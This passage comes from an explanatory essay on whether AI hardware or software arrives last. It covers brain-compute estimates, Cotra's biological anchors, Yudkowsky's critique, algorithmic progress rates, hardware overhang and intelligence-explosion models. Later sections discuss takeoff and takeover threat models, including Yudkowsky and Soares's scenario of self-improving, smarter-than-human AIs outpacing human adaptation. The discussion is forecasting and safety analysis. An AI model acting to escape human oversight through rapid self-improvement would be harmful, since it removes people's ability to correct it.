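The world's stock of brain-equivalents is also smaller when measured by memory instead of arithmetic. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could match the arithmetic of 20 million brains at 10^15 operations per second each. If each has 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold only about 16,000 separate brains of 10^14 bytes. This limit applies less to identical copies, which could share most of their stored data.

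Memory bandwidth is harder to compare. If a computer had to read one byte from memory for each of the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that reach the brain's synapses every second, it would need 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second, the bandwidth of 3 to 300 H100s. The brain doesn't move data this way, and a computer could avoid some of the reads by reading a number once and using it for several copies of the program.

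Chip designers have been working on this weakness. Epoch AI now rates chips by how many requests they can serve at once when running AI agents, which depends on memory, bandwidth and links between chips as well as arithmetic. According to a Russian-language account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 (an H100 with more memory). The index is theoretical, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted capacity. Epoch expects a smaller gain of about 2.2-fold from Nvidia's next generation.

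### Lifetime and copying

A brain lasts about 70 years, while a chip lasts several. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Owners stop using chips for the largest training runs mostly because better ones are available. If price-performance grows by 49% a year, the same money buys almost five times as much computing power after 3.9 years. This makes the brain's durability a smaller advantage than it looks, because software can move to a newer chip and run faster.

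Brains can't pass on their learning this way. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that animals learn individually, whereas each customer's copy of a trained program is "born" fully educated. A trillion-byte model takes 80 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second. Each person needs about two decades from birth to complete a university education.

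## Whether cheap hardware brings the software

A computer with the brain's processing power won't do a brain's work until someone has the right program for it. Shulman and Sandberg's statement of the hardware argument makes this step explicit as its second premise:

1. Within several decades, more processing power than the human brain has will be inexpensive.
2. Once it is inexpensive, developers will probably produce software with broadly human-level abilities within two decades.
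3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

They found versions of the argument in the work of Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's summary of the same work, allows up to 30 years for the software instead of 20, so there was evidently no firm figure for the delay.

At the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the first premise is true or nearly true, because a chip costing about $25,000 has supplied that much computing power since 2022. Under the second premise, developers should then produce the software by about 2042, or by 2052 if the period starts when $1,000 buys the same computing power, around 2032. It is too early to check the second premise against either date, but there is plenty of evidence on whether more computing power makes the software easier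 to produce.

### Moravec's reasons and his critics

Moravec believed that the abilities of AI programs had depended on the computing power researchers could afford. In his 1998 article on when hardware would match the brain, he observed that individual AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from the 1960s until 1990. Computers became much cheaper over those decades, but laboratories used the savings to give more people their own machines. The power available to each program then doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country, after decades of seemingly little progress.

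Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* allowed almost no time for developing the software. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations a second by about 2010, and human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years early, without human-level AI. If that figure is right for the brain, a two-decade delay between hardware and software would end in 2028.

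The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers objected to the second premise on the grounds that having fast hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to program it. This is true, but the premise only requires that cheap hardware make it likely that someone will work out how within a certain time. Cheap hardware could do so by letting researchers try more ideas, or by making cruder ideas good enough.

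Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that cheap hardware leads to better software and found a weak effect in many fields. Better hardware had brought striking improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, and it let researchers use larger datasets. It had also helped indirectly, as the growing computer industry drew more clever people into computer science. But better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

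That last comparison is less damaging to Moravec than it sounds, because hardware can be essential to progress even if performance doesn't improve in proportion to it. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, plotted the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s and found nearly a straight line, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player 100 points ahead should beat the other about 64% of the time. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed number of points, a billionfold increase adds only about thirty times that number.

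Shulman and Sandberg suspected that AI depended on a few rare insights, which more researchers might not find much sooner. Ten thousand people probably can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten years, because each experiment takes time and the next one may depend on its result.

The best evidence for Moravec's side came after their review. Neural networks took over much of AI after 2012, when a network called AlexNet did far better than earlier programs at classifying photographs. As Epoch AI points out, researchers had proposed many of the successful methods decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only when computers were powerful enough to run them.

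### Champion-level chess on a 1994 computer

Running a new chess program at an old machine's speed separates the effect of software from that of hardware. hippke did this with Stockfish 8, released in 2016, by simulating 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of Stockfish and a series of older programs. hippke slowed the copies by limiting the number of positions they could search, then used old benchmarks to convert each limit to a speed in MIPS and processor release dates to convert that speed to a year.

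Stockfish had an Elo rating of about 3,400 when running at about 100,000 MIPS, the speed of a good computer in 2019. At 68 MIPS it still played at 2,850, the level of Garry Kasparov when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A 486 personal computer from 1994 ran at 70 MIPS. Slowing the program about 1,500-fold lowered its rating by 550 points, or roughly 50 points for each halving of speed.

The margin for error is comfortable. hippke thought that the speeds could be wrong by perhaps 20% and the dates by up to two years. The test also allowed the program more memory than such an old machine would normally have had, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish would have rated about 3,000 on an ordinary 300 MHz computer from 1997. That is about 150 points above Kasparov, so Stockfish should have scored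 about 70% against him.

How much the software had improved depends on which older program it is compared with. hippke puts the gain over ordinary chess programs of the 1990s at 100 to 1,000 times in computing power. The gain is about 44,000-fold over Deep Blue, which Moravec rated at 3 million MIPS for chess. Deep Blue used simple algorithms and compensated with speed.

Critics of the second premise can point out that people had adequate hardware on their desks for up to 22 years before this program existed. The delay was probably shorter, since some earlier program may also have been good enough. Yet Kasparov lost in 1997, only three years after the 486 came out, because IBM could afford a machine fast enough to win with worse software. This helps Moravec's argument if AI in general works like chess, where a program that searches more positions reliably plays better.

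Better software can't make up for every shortage of hardware. The advantage of modern chess programs shrank on machines older than the 486, and hippke expected future chess algorithms to stay within three orders of magnitude of the old ones.

### Training changes the threshold

Stockfish's programmers knew how to write a chess program, but nobody knows how to write one with general human abilities. Machine learning removes the need to know, because training produces the software. The second premise then depends on how much compute the training takes, not on the FLOP/s needed to run the trained program.

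Developers have trained language models with more computation than a human brain performs by age 32, but those models could not do everything a person can. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 10^24 FLOP in 32 years (about 10^9 seconds), and one that performs 10^17 FLOP/s would perform 10^26. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2022, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, which exceeds the brain's total on every estimate in the working range. The models may have fallen short partly because a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a model starts with random numbers.

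Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for such differences in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a "transformative model", whose copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report offers six guesses, or anchors, for the training compute required with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI's summary gives these medians and weights:

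| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
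| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six guesses are far too low. Cotra adjusted the lifetime figure upwards, to well above 10^24, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's and because a low figure would have implied that existing training runs already had a good chance of producing transformative AI. For evolution, Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm.

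Three of the anchors, with 65% of the weight between them, treat the AI as a neural network that uses as much computation as the brain. For these,

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds of training.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. Larger networks need more training examples. The length of each example is the "horizon", the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but a model that learns to run a company might get it only after months. Cotra considered the right horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

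The other half of the forecast concerns how much computation developers can afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Together these assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

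The forecast assumes that the software will arrive once somebody can afford to train it. Cotra defended this assumption as giving a rough upper limit on the wait, since training one enormous model is a brute-force method and researchers may find a cheaper method. But Cotra thought the forecast was too optimistic about early dates because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation.

### Yudkowsky's objection

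Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned about superhuman AI since the early 2000s, thought that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* consists mostly of imaginary conversations with forecasters, whose lines Yudkowsky made up. The argument in it is that the date of human-level AI depends on three quantities:

- how much computing power is available at each date
- how much people know about building AI at each date
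- how much computing power it takes to build AI with a given amount of knowledge.

Forecasters can plot the growth of hardware but not progress in software. Yudkowsky compares them to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Yudkowsky thinks the brain doesn't help with the other two, because a machine will use computation so differently. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky sees no better reason to base a forecast on matching the brain's FLOP. The comparison with electricity goes too far, because computation is more closely related to ability. Larger training runs have produced better language models in a fairly predictable way, though this relationship can be measured in neural networks without reference to the brain.

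Yudkowsky also expected the estimates to be too high, because as knowledge accumulates, building AI should take less computing power, often through a method that forecasters haven't thought of. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but only as a steady reduction in the computing power needed. Yudkowsky calculated that if such a rate had applied in the past, a program using the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program. He found this unbelievable, because some advances make possible what older methods couldn't do with any realistic amount of computing power.

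### How the forecast has fared

Cotra correctly predicted that most AI progress after 2020 would come from larger training runs, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, also came close on spending and the price of computation. But her date of around 2050 looks much too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch AI measured an improvement of about 200% a year.

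Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet test their improvements on it directly. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made most of the possible gains. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the forecast.

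Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions implied that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The measured rate was 10.7-fold. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, twelve orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's range. Closing that gap takes 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the measured rate. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version of the model in 2025, the forecast date moved to 2030.

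The anchors may also have been too high. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, which is ten times the lifetime anchor but only a thousandth of the short-horizon one. By late 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If task length fairly indicates the horizon, they reached the middle of the medium-horizon range on far less than 3 × 10^34 FLOP. They are not yet transformative in Cotra's sense, so the anchors could still prove right for transformative AI, but the evidence favours Yudkowsky's view that the estimates would be too high.

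Yudkowsky was less accurate about how the progress would come about. Alexander found no sign by early 2026 of the new approach that Yudkowsky thought would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. The nearest candidate was the models introduced in 2024 that reason at length before they answer, which Alexander considered too small a change to count. However, Yudkowsky had predicted earlier dates because he thought that either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find something else, and so far current methods have been succeeding quickly.

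### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress, which upset Cotra's forecast. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability in the main stage of training fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate had reached fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, including gains from the later stages of training.

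MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. Its result depends heavily on a few starting points, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used so much computation for their level of ability that almost any competent successor looks efficient by comparison. MIRI's higher rate is useful for predicting how soon a smaller company can match a leading model, but not how fast the leading companies advance.

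Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that even threefold is misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues about the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models (LLMs). The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. Suppose it is 10 times as efficient as those designs at 2018 training sizes and 100 times as efficient at 2025 sizes. A developer who adopted it in 2018 and then only trained larger models would seem, by Ho's method, to have improved its algorithms another tenfold. Ho has largely accepted this point.

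Apart from the transformer, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the remaining improvement came from better training data and fitting the software to particular chips. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. For example, if a company's new chips are harder to use fully and its engineers restore the old level of use, their work only lets the company benefit from hardware already counted.

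A small language model called nanochat provides a rough check. It matches GPT-2, a 2019 model that cost about $43,000 to train, but can be trained for $73. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving over seven years into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. The factors other than hardware together cut the cost about 100-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total and doesn't claim to be an expert on training language models, so the division is only plausible.

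### Finding algorithms takes hardware

If an algorithm helps more in larger training runs, cheaper hardware increases measured software progress. Cheaper hardware may also help researchers find such algorithms. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and ran small tests. It found that the most important advances had needed large amounts of computation to develop and confirm, and that researchers couldn't simply work them out on small models and scale them up.

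One example is how developers choose between a larger model and more training data. They used a poor rule until 2022, when DeepMind published a better one with its Chinchilla model. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. A laboratory with 2012 computers would have had no reason to look for the better rule and no way to find it.

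This strengthens the second premise. Shulman and Sandberg treated insights as something that hardware did little to speed up, but in modern AI much of the insight comes from experiments that only large computers can run. Because these experiments take far more hardware than a finished model needs, the price of hardware that matches one brain is also less useful for predicting when AI will arrive.

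### Could a different algorithm need far less?

Nearly all of this recent evidence comes from one family of methods. Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a different family, closer to how the brain learns, and to need very little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, once developers had spent a few years making the software efficient.

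Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of the spikes that reach synapses each second. He prefers the lower part of the range, at most 10^14, and allows one FLOP per spike, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly more than the card's 8.3 × 10^13. He expects to need perhaps 100 times less than this, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication.

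The Super Nintendo, an old video game console, ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz computers could emulate it well enough for most games. Perfect emulation took roughly a hundred times as much computing power, and a programmer who attempted it struggled to make it run on a 3-gigahertz machine.

Byrnes thinks memory is less of an obstacle than the number of synapses suggests. In his view, the brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits of information that can't be compressed further. This would take up 12.5 gigabytes, about half of the card's memory.

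In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extended the claim to training. He expects the new method to need a thousand times less training compute than the language models of 2022. An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train PaLM. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system made of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, and people have used brains of the same design to learn to farm, do science and build rockets. He concludes that a learning algorithm that powerful must exist and that nobody has yet worked it out.

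Many forecasters disagree about the hardware. In early 2023, the median answer on the forecasting site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first appearance, the combined speed of 3,600 RTX 4090s. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. Without it, the estimate slightly exceeds the card's peak speed, which the card reaches only on large, full blocks of numbers. Only a small and constantly changing fraction of the brain's synapses is active at any moment. A program with that pattern of activity would leave much of the card idle unless programmers found a way to rearrange the work.

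Critics also ask why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable fields, but gives examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He notes that mathematicians have often worked hard to find proofs that look simple afterwards, and that the same may be true of the algorithm. He expects language models to help in the search for it, but no more than earlier research tools such as Google did.

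The largest gains in language models have come from methods that work best at large scale, which is another reason for doubt. A learner also has to try things and find out how well they worked, which can take a lot of time and equipment however good its algorithm is. Byrnes would reply that the human brain needs only 20 watts and a few decades of experience.

He claims that language models will never reach general human ability, which their progress since 2025 has made harder to believe. He also claims that an algorithm exists that needs much less computing power, and this could be true even if language models reach that ability first. If it is true, people have been able to buy sufficient hardware in shops since Nvidia released the RTX 4090 in 2022, and further growth in computing power is no guide to when someone will think of the program.

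## Why late software could bring a sudden change

If only an idea is missing, as Byrnes believes, computers keep getting cheaper while people look for it. In 2010 Shulman and Sandberg considered what would happen once somebody found it, and argued that the speed of the change depends on whether hardware or software arrives last.

### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

The argument assumes that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware it runs on, whether it runs as many copies or as one faster or bigger system. Greater effective intelligence then speeds up progress, because the AIs can work on improving AI.

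Suppose researchers know how to write a human-level AI and lack only a computer that can run it. They will run it as soon as they can afford the hardware, so the first human-level AI will take up nearly all the hardware its makers can get. That leaves little for further copies, so the number of AIs will then grow about as fast as hardware improves.

If software is the last thing missing, computers become powerful enough before anyone has the program, and hardware goes on improving for years. When researchers finally have the program, they also have a large inference overhang.

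In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early change that begins gradually, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. A late but smooth change seemed hard to argue for coherently. A few months later, Salamon wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, which would make the sharp change more likely.

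Human-level AI could arrive late and still arrive smoothly if it needs far more computing power than the brain estimates suggest, or if chips stop improving too soon. In either case, it would be decades away, and its makers would still be short of hardware when it came. Sandberg left out this possibility by assuming that cheap computers would match the brain by about 2040.

### What a ten-year delay leaves

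Suppose hardware price-performance doubles every two years, and a laboratory's budget in year 0 would be just enough to run one copy of a human-level AI. If the software doesn't arrive until year 10, the same budget can pay for 2^(10/2) = 32 copies.

| Year | Copies if the software arrives in year 0 | Copies if it arrives in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 |
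| 12 | 64 | 64 |

With late software, the laboratory has no more AIs in year 10 than it would have had with early software, and it may well have fewer, since early AIs could have spent the decade improving chips. But the number jumps straight to 32 instead of rising from 1 over ten years, so people have no time to adjust.

At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, the factor would be 54 instead of 32, and a laboratory that also spent ten times as much could run 540 copies if it could have run one in year 0. Even 540 competent engineers wouldn't transform the world, but the laboratory may have been able to run many more than one copy in year 0, and the total would be proportionally larger.

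Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. If the same is true of the first human-level AI, a large number of copies could run as soon as it is trained, even if it arrives early.

However, the first such AI might need a lot of computation for each task. Forethought considers an AI that has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Current models that reason at length before answering also use extra computation to get better results. The change could therefore still be gradual.

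### Whether copies add up

The reason for expecting late software was that adding researchers doesn't bring the necessary insights much sooner. Sandberg's premise about hardware fits poorly with this, because adding AI researchers would have the same problem. Faster copies would help more than extra ones. At 30 times human speed, an AI does ten years of thinking in four months, although its experiments may take as long as before.

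Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts rough numbers on this difference. In its simplest model of AI software research,

speed-up = n^0.3 × s^0.5,

where n is the increase in the number of researchers and s is the increase in their thinking speed. The exponent for speed is 0.5 because the model gives thinking and experiments equal weight. The exponent for numbers is lower because people working in parallel get in one another's way. Thirty times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8-fold, and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. By the same formula, the 32-fold surplus from a ten-year delay would speed up research 2.8-fold as extra copies, or 5.7-fold as extra speed. These exponents are guesses, but they show how far the gain could fall short of proportional.

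The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that more hardware makes even a single system proportionally more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but he points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

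This is a good reason to doubt that spare hardware would produce a vastly smarter AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would produce a large AI workforce. Spare hardware could transform work that divides easily but do much less for research, which the explosion Sandberg described depends on.

### One step or many

The argument for an abrupt change also assumes that the software arrives more or less complete. If weaker versions come first, people will run them on the available hardware, and human-level AI will replace systems that are only slightly worse.

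AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) argues that easy copying can enlarge a jump in progress that has some other cause, but that it is hard to see how copying could start one. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers at almost no cost, but this doesn't suddenly improve the world's ability to play music, because those computers already have players that are nearly as good. The group accepts that human-level software appearing in 2018 would have spread quickly and caused a jump, because it would have been so much better than anything else computers were doing.

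Jumps of that kind are rare. AI Impacts had verified only about five technological advances that each equaled more than ten years of earlier progress. A jump in computer chess in 2007 equaled a little over five years.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) also argues that before anyone builds a powerful AI, somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse version, which would already transform the world. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling still means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

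People who believe AI is missing a single insight reply that without it, an AI can't make good use of any amount of hardware, while the first AI to have it can use all the hardware available. On this view, there may be no slightly worse version of that first AI. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether such insights exist, Christiano said that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work. He thought this was especially true in large industries such as chipmaking and machine learning, where many people have already looked for such ideas.

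Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the question for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* and also expect no large jumps. Thousands of researchers divide AI into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, the unsolved ones limit what a breakthrough in one can achieve. If the problems are alternative routes to progress, good and bad luck tend to average out.

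Experience with language models mostly supports this. Researchers have predicted average scores across many tasks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in training compute. Individual tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few on which accuracy rose from chance to more than 90% between one model and the next. In the two cases they describe, developers had increased training compute by a factor of roughly ten or more.

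However, the DeepMind team allows that a new paradigm could break the pattern, and believers in late software expect one. The team also mentions a more ordinary danger, that somebody outside the laboratories might find a technique that makes existing models much more capable. Users everywhere would then have the new abilities before anyone had tested them for safety. This would be an algorithmic overhang, and people could use it up almost overnight because the models would already be running on many chips.

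Shah and colleagues define smooth progress relative to its inputs, which are computing power, data and research effort. If AI takes over the research, research effort could multiply within months, and abilities could rise very quickly while progress still counts as smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one beside it. Davidson forecast in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

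So far, weaker versions of the software have come first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote a few per cent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. For current methods, then, Christiano and AI Impacts seem to be right that there will be no hardware overhang when human-level software arrives. An entirely different algorithm could still create one if it used existing chips far better.

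### Thresholds

Even if AI improves smoothly and uses every available chip, its effects could change abruptly once it passes a certain level. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They point out that the transition from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual, but too fast for other animals to adapt.

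Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that needs a large fraction of the world's computing power. It might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and before long there could be a thousand smarter-than-human AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people. They think AI could become much more efficient, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses only as much as a large light bulb.

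Steady improvement in an AI's accuracy can produce a sudden jump in its usefulness. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes fewer than 1% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. These small gains on each step would turn a system that is useless to an employer into a useful one. Shah and colleagues report that many sudden jumps in test results disappear when researchers choose a smoother measure, but they acknowledge that people may care more about the measure that jumps.

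Machines' uneven abilities could create another threshold. To replace a person completely, a machine must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will probably be far better than a person at some of them. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for every road might be superb at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that new technology usually works alongside people before it replaces them, which makes the effect more gradual.

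The comparison with chimpanzees is less persuasive. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for science or industry, so AI Impacts argues that their late success at these tells us little about the progress of engineers who aim for such abilities from the start. Much of that success may also have come from language and shared knowledge, not from cleverer individuals. Other technologies have thresholds too, as the DeepMind team notes, but large jumps are still rare.

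The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version of the threshold argument in 1959, which Shah and colleagues quote. Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to a critical size, so there would be only a very short period between having no very good machines and having a great many. AI has become useful well before reaching human level, which makes that threshold less likely, but there could still be a threshold at which AI can do research without people.

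### Creating an overhang afterwards

If AI systems doing AI research find software that halves the hardware each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the larger group can look for the next improvement. A software-driven intelligence explosion is a period in which this cycle makes progress faster and faster. It could create an overhang even if the first human-level AI used every chip its makers had.

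Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the general process with a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes. As Thorstad summarises the book, Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. One is that people could use spare hardware to run a new AI on faster or more numerous machines. Bostrom thought a takeoff would very likely last between minutes and years. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

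Thorstad replies that good ideas become harder to find. To keep chips improving at the same rate between 1971 and 2014, the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold. But those figures don't clearly support the sceptical view. Research effort doubled about four times, while chips went through about 21 doublings, at one every two years. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty.

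Thorstad's stronger objection is that an intelligence explosion must continue through many orders of magnitude, and a single bottleneck could slow it. If engineers can speed up only nine tenths of a process, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The objection is weaker against the original overhang argument, which depends on only one large increase in the number of copies.

### When the cycle speeds up

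Whether the cycle accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers.

| Case | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
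| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

If each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last, the growing workforce can't keep up and progress slows. If it needs fewer than twice as many, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the second row, the times add up to 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ... = 8 months, so the model gives infinitely many doublings within 8 months. In reality, progress would slow as the software approached its physical limits.

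Economists use r for the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Shah and colleagues report one estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Forethought cites 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation in 2026 were still too small to start an explosion, but newer systems were probably getting close.

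A value of r below 1 could still produce a large overhang. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After about ten months, the same hardware does 32 times as much, which matches the overhang left by ten years of hardware progress in the earlier example.

Forethought's later paper simulates what would happen if AI replaced every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that computing power stays fixed and that r is probably around 1.2. It gives about a 60% chance that better software would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years.

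To show what six years of progress might mean, Forethought starts with 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. By one rough estimate, the same hardware could later run 30 million much more capable AIs, a thousand times as many, at 120 times human speed. Forethought warns against trusting its exact figures, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits is largely guesswork.

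### Experiments need hardware too

The estimates of r come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. Without that growth, progress could slow sharply, no matter how many AI researchers there were. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, leaving fewer for their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power in AI laboratories. In its main model, the two are good substitutes, so many AI researchers could keep progress going. In a second model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and labour can hardly replace computing power, so extra researchers would add little without more of it. The paper had only limited data, and Chan and colleagues still considered the question open in September 2026.

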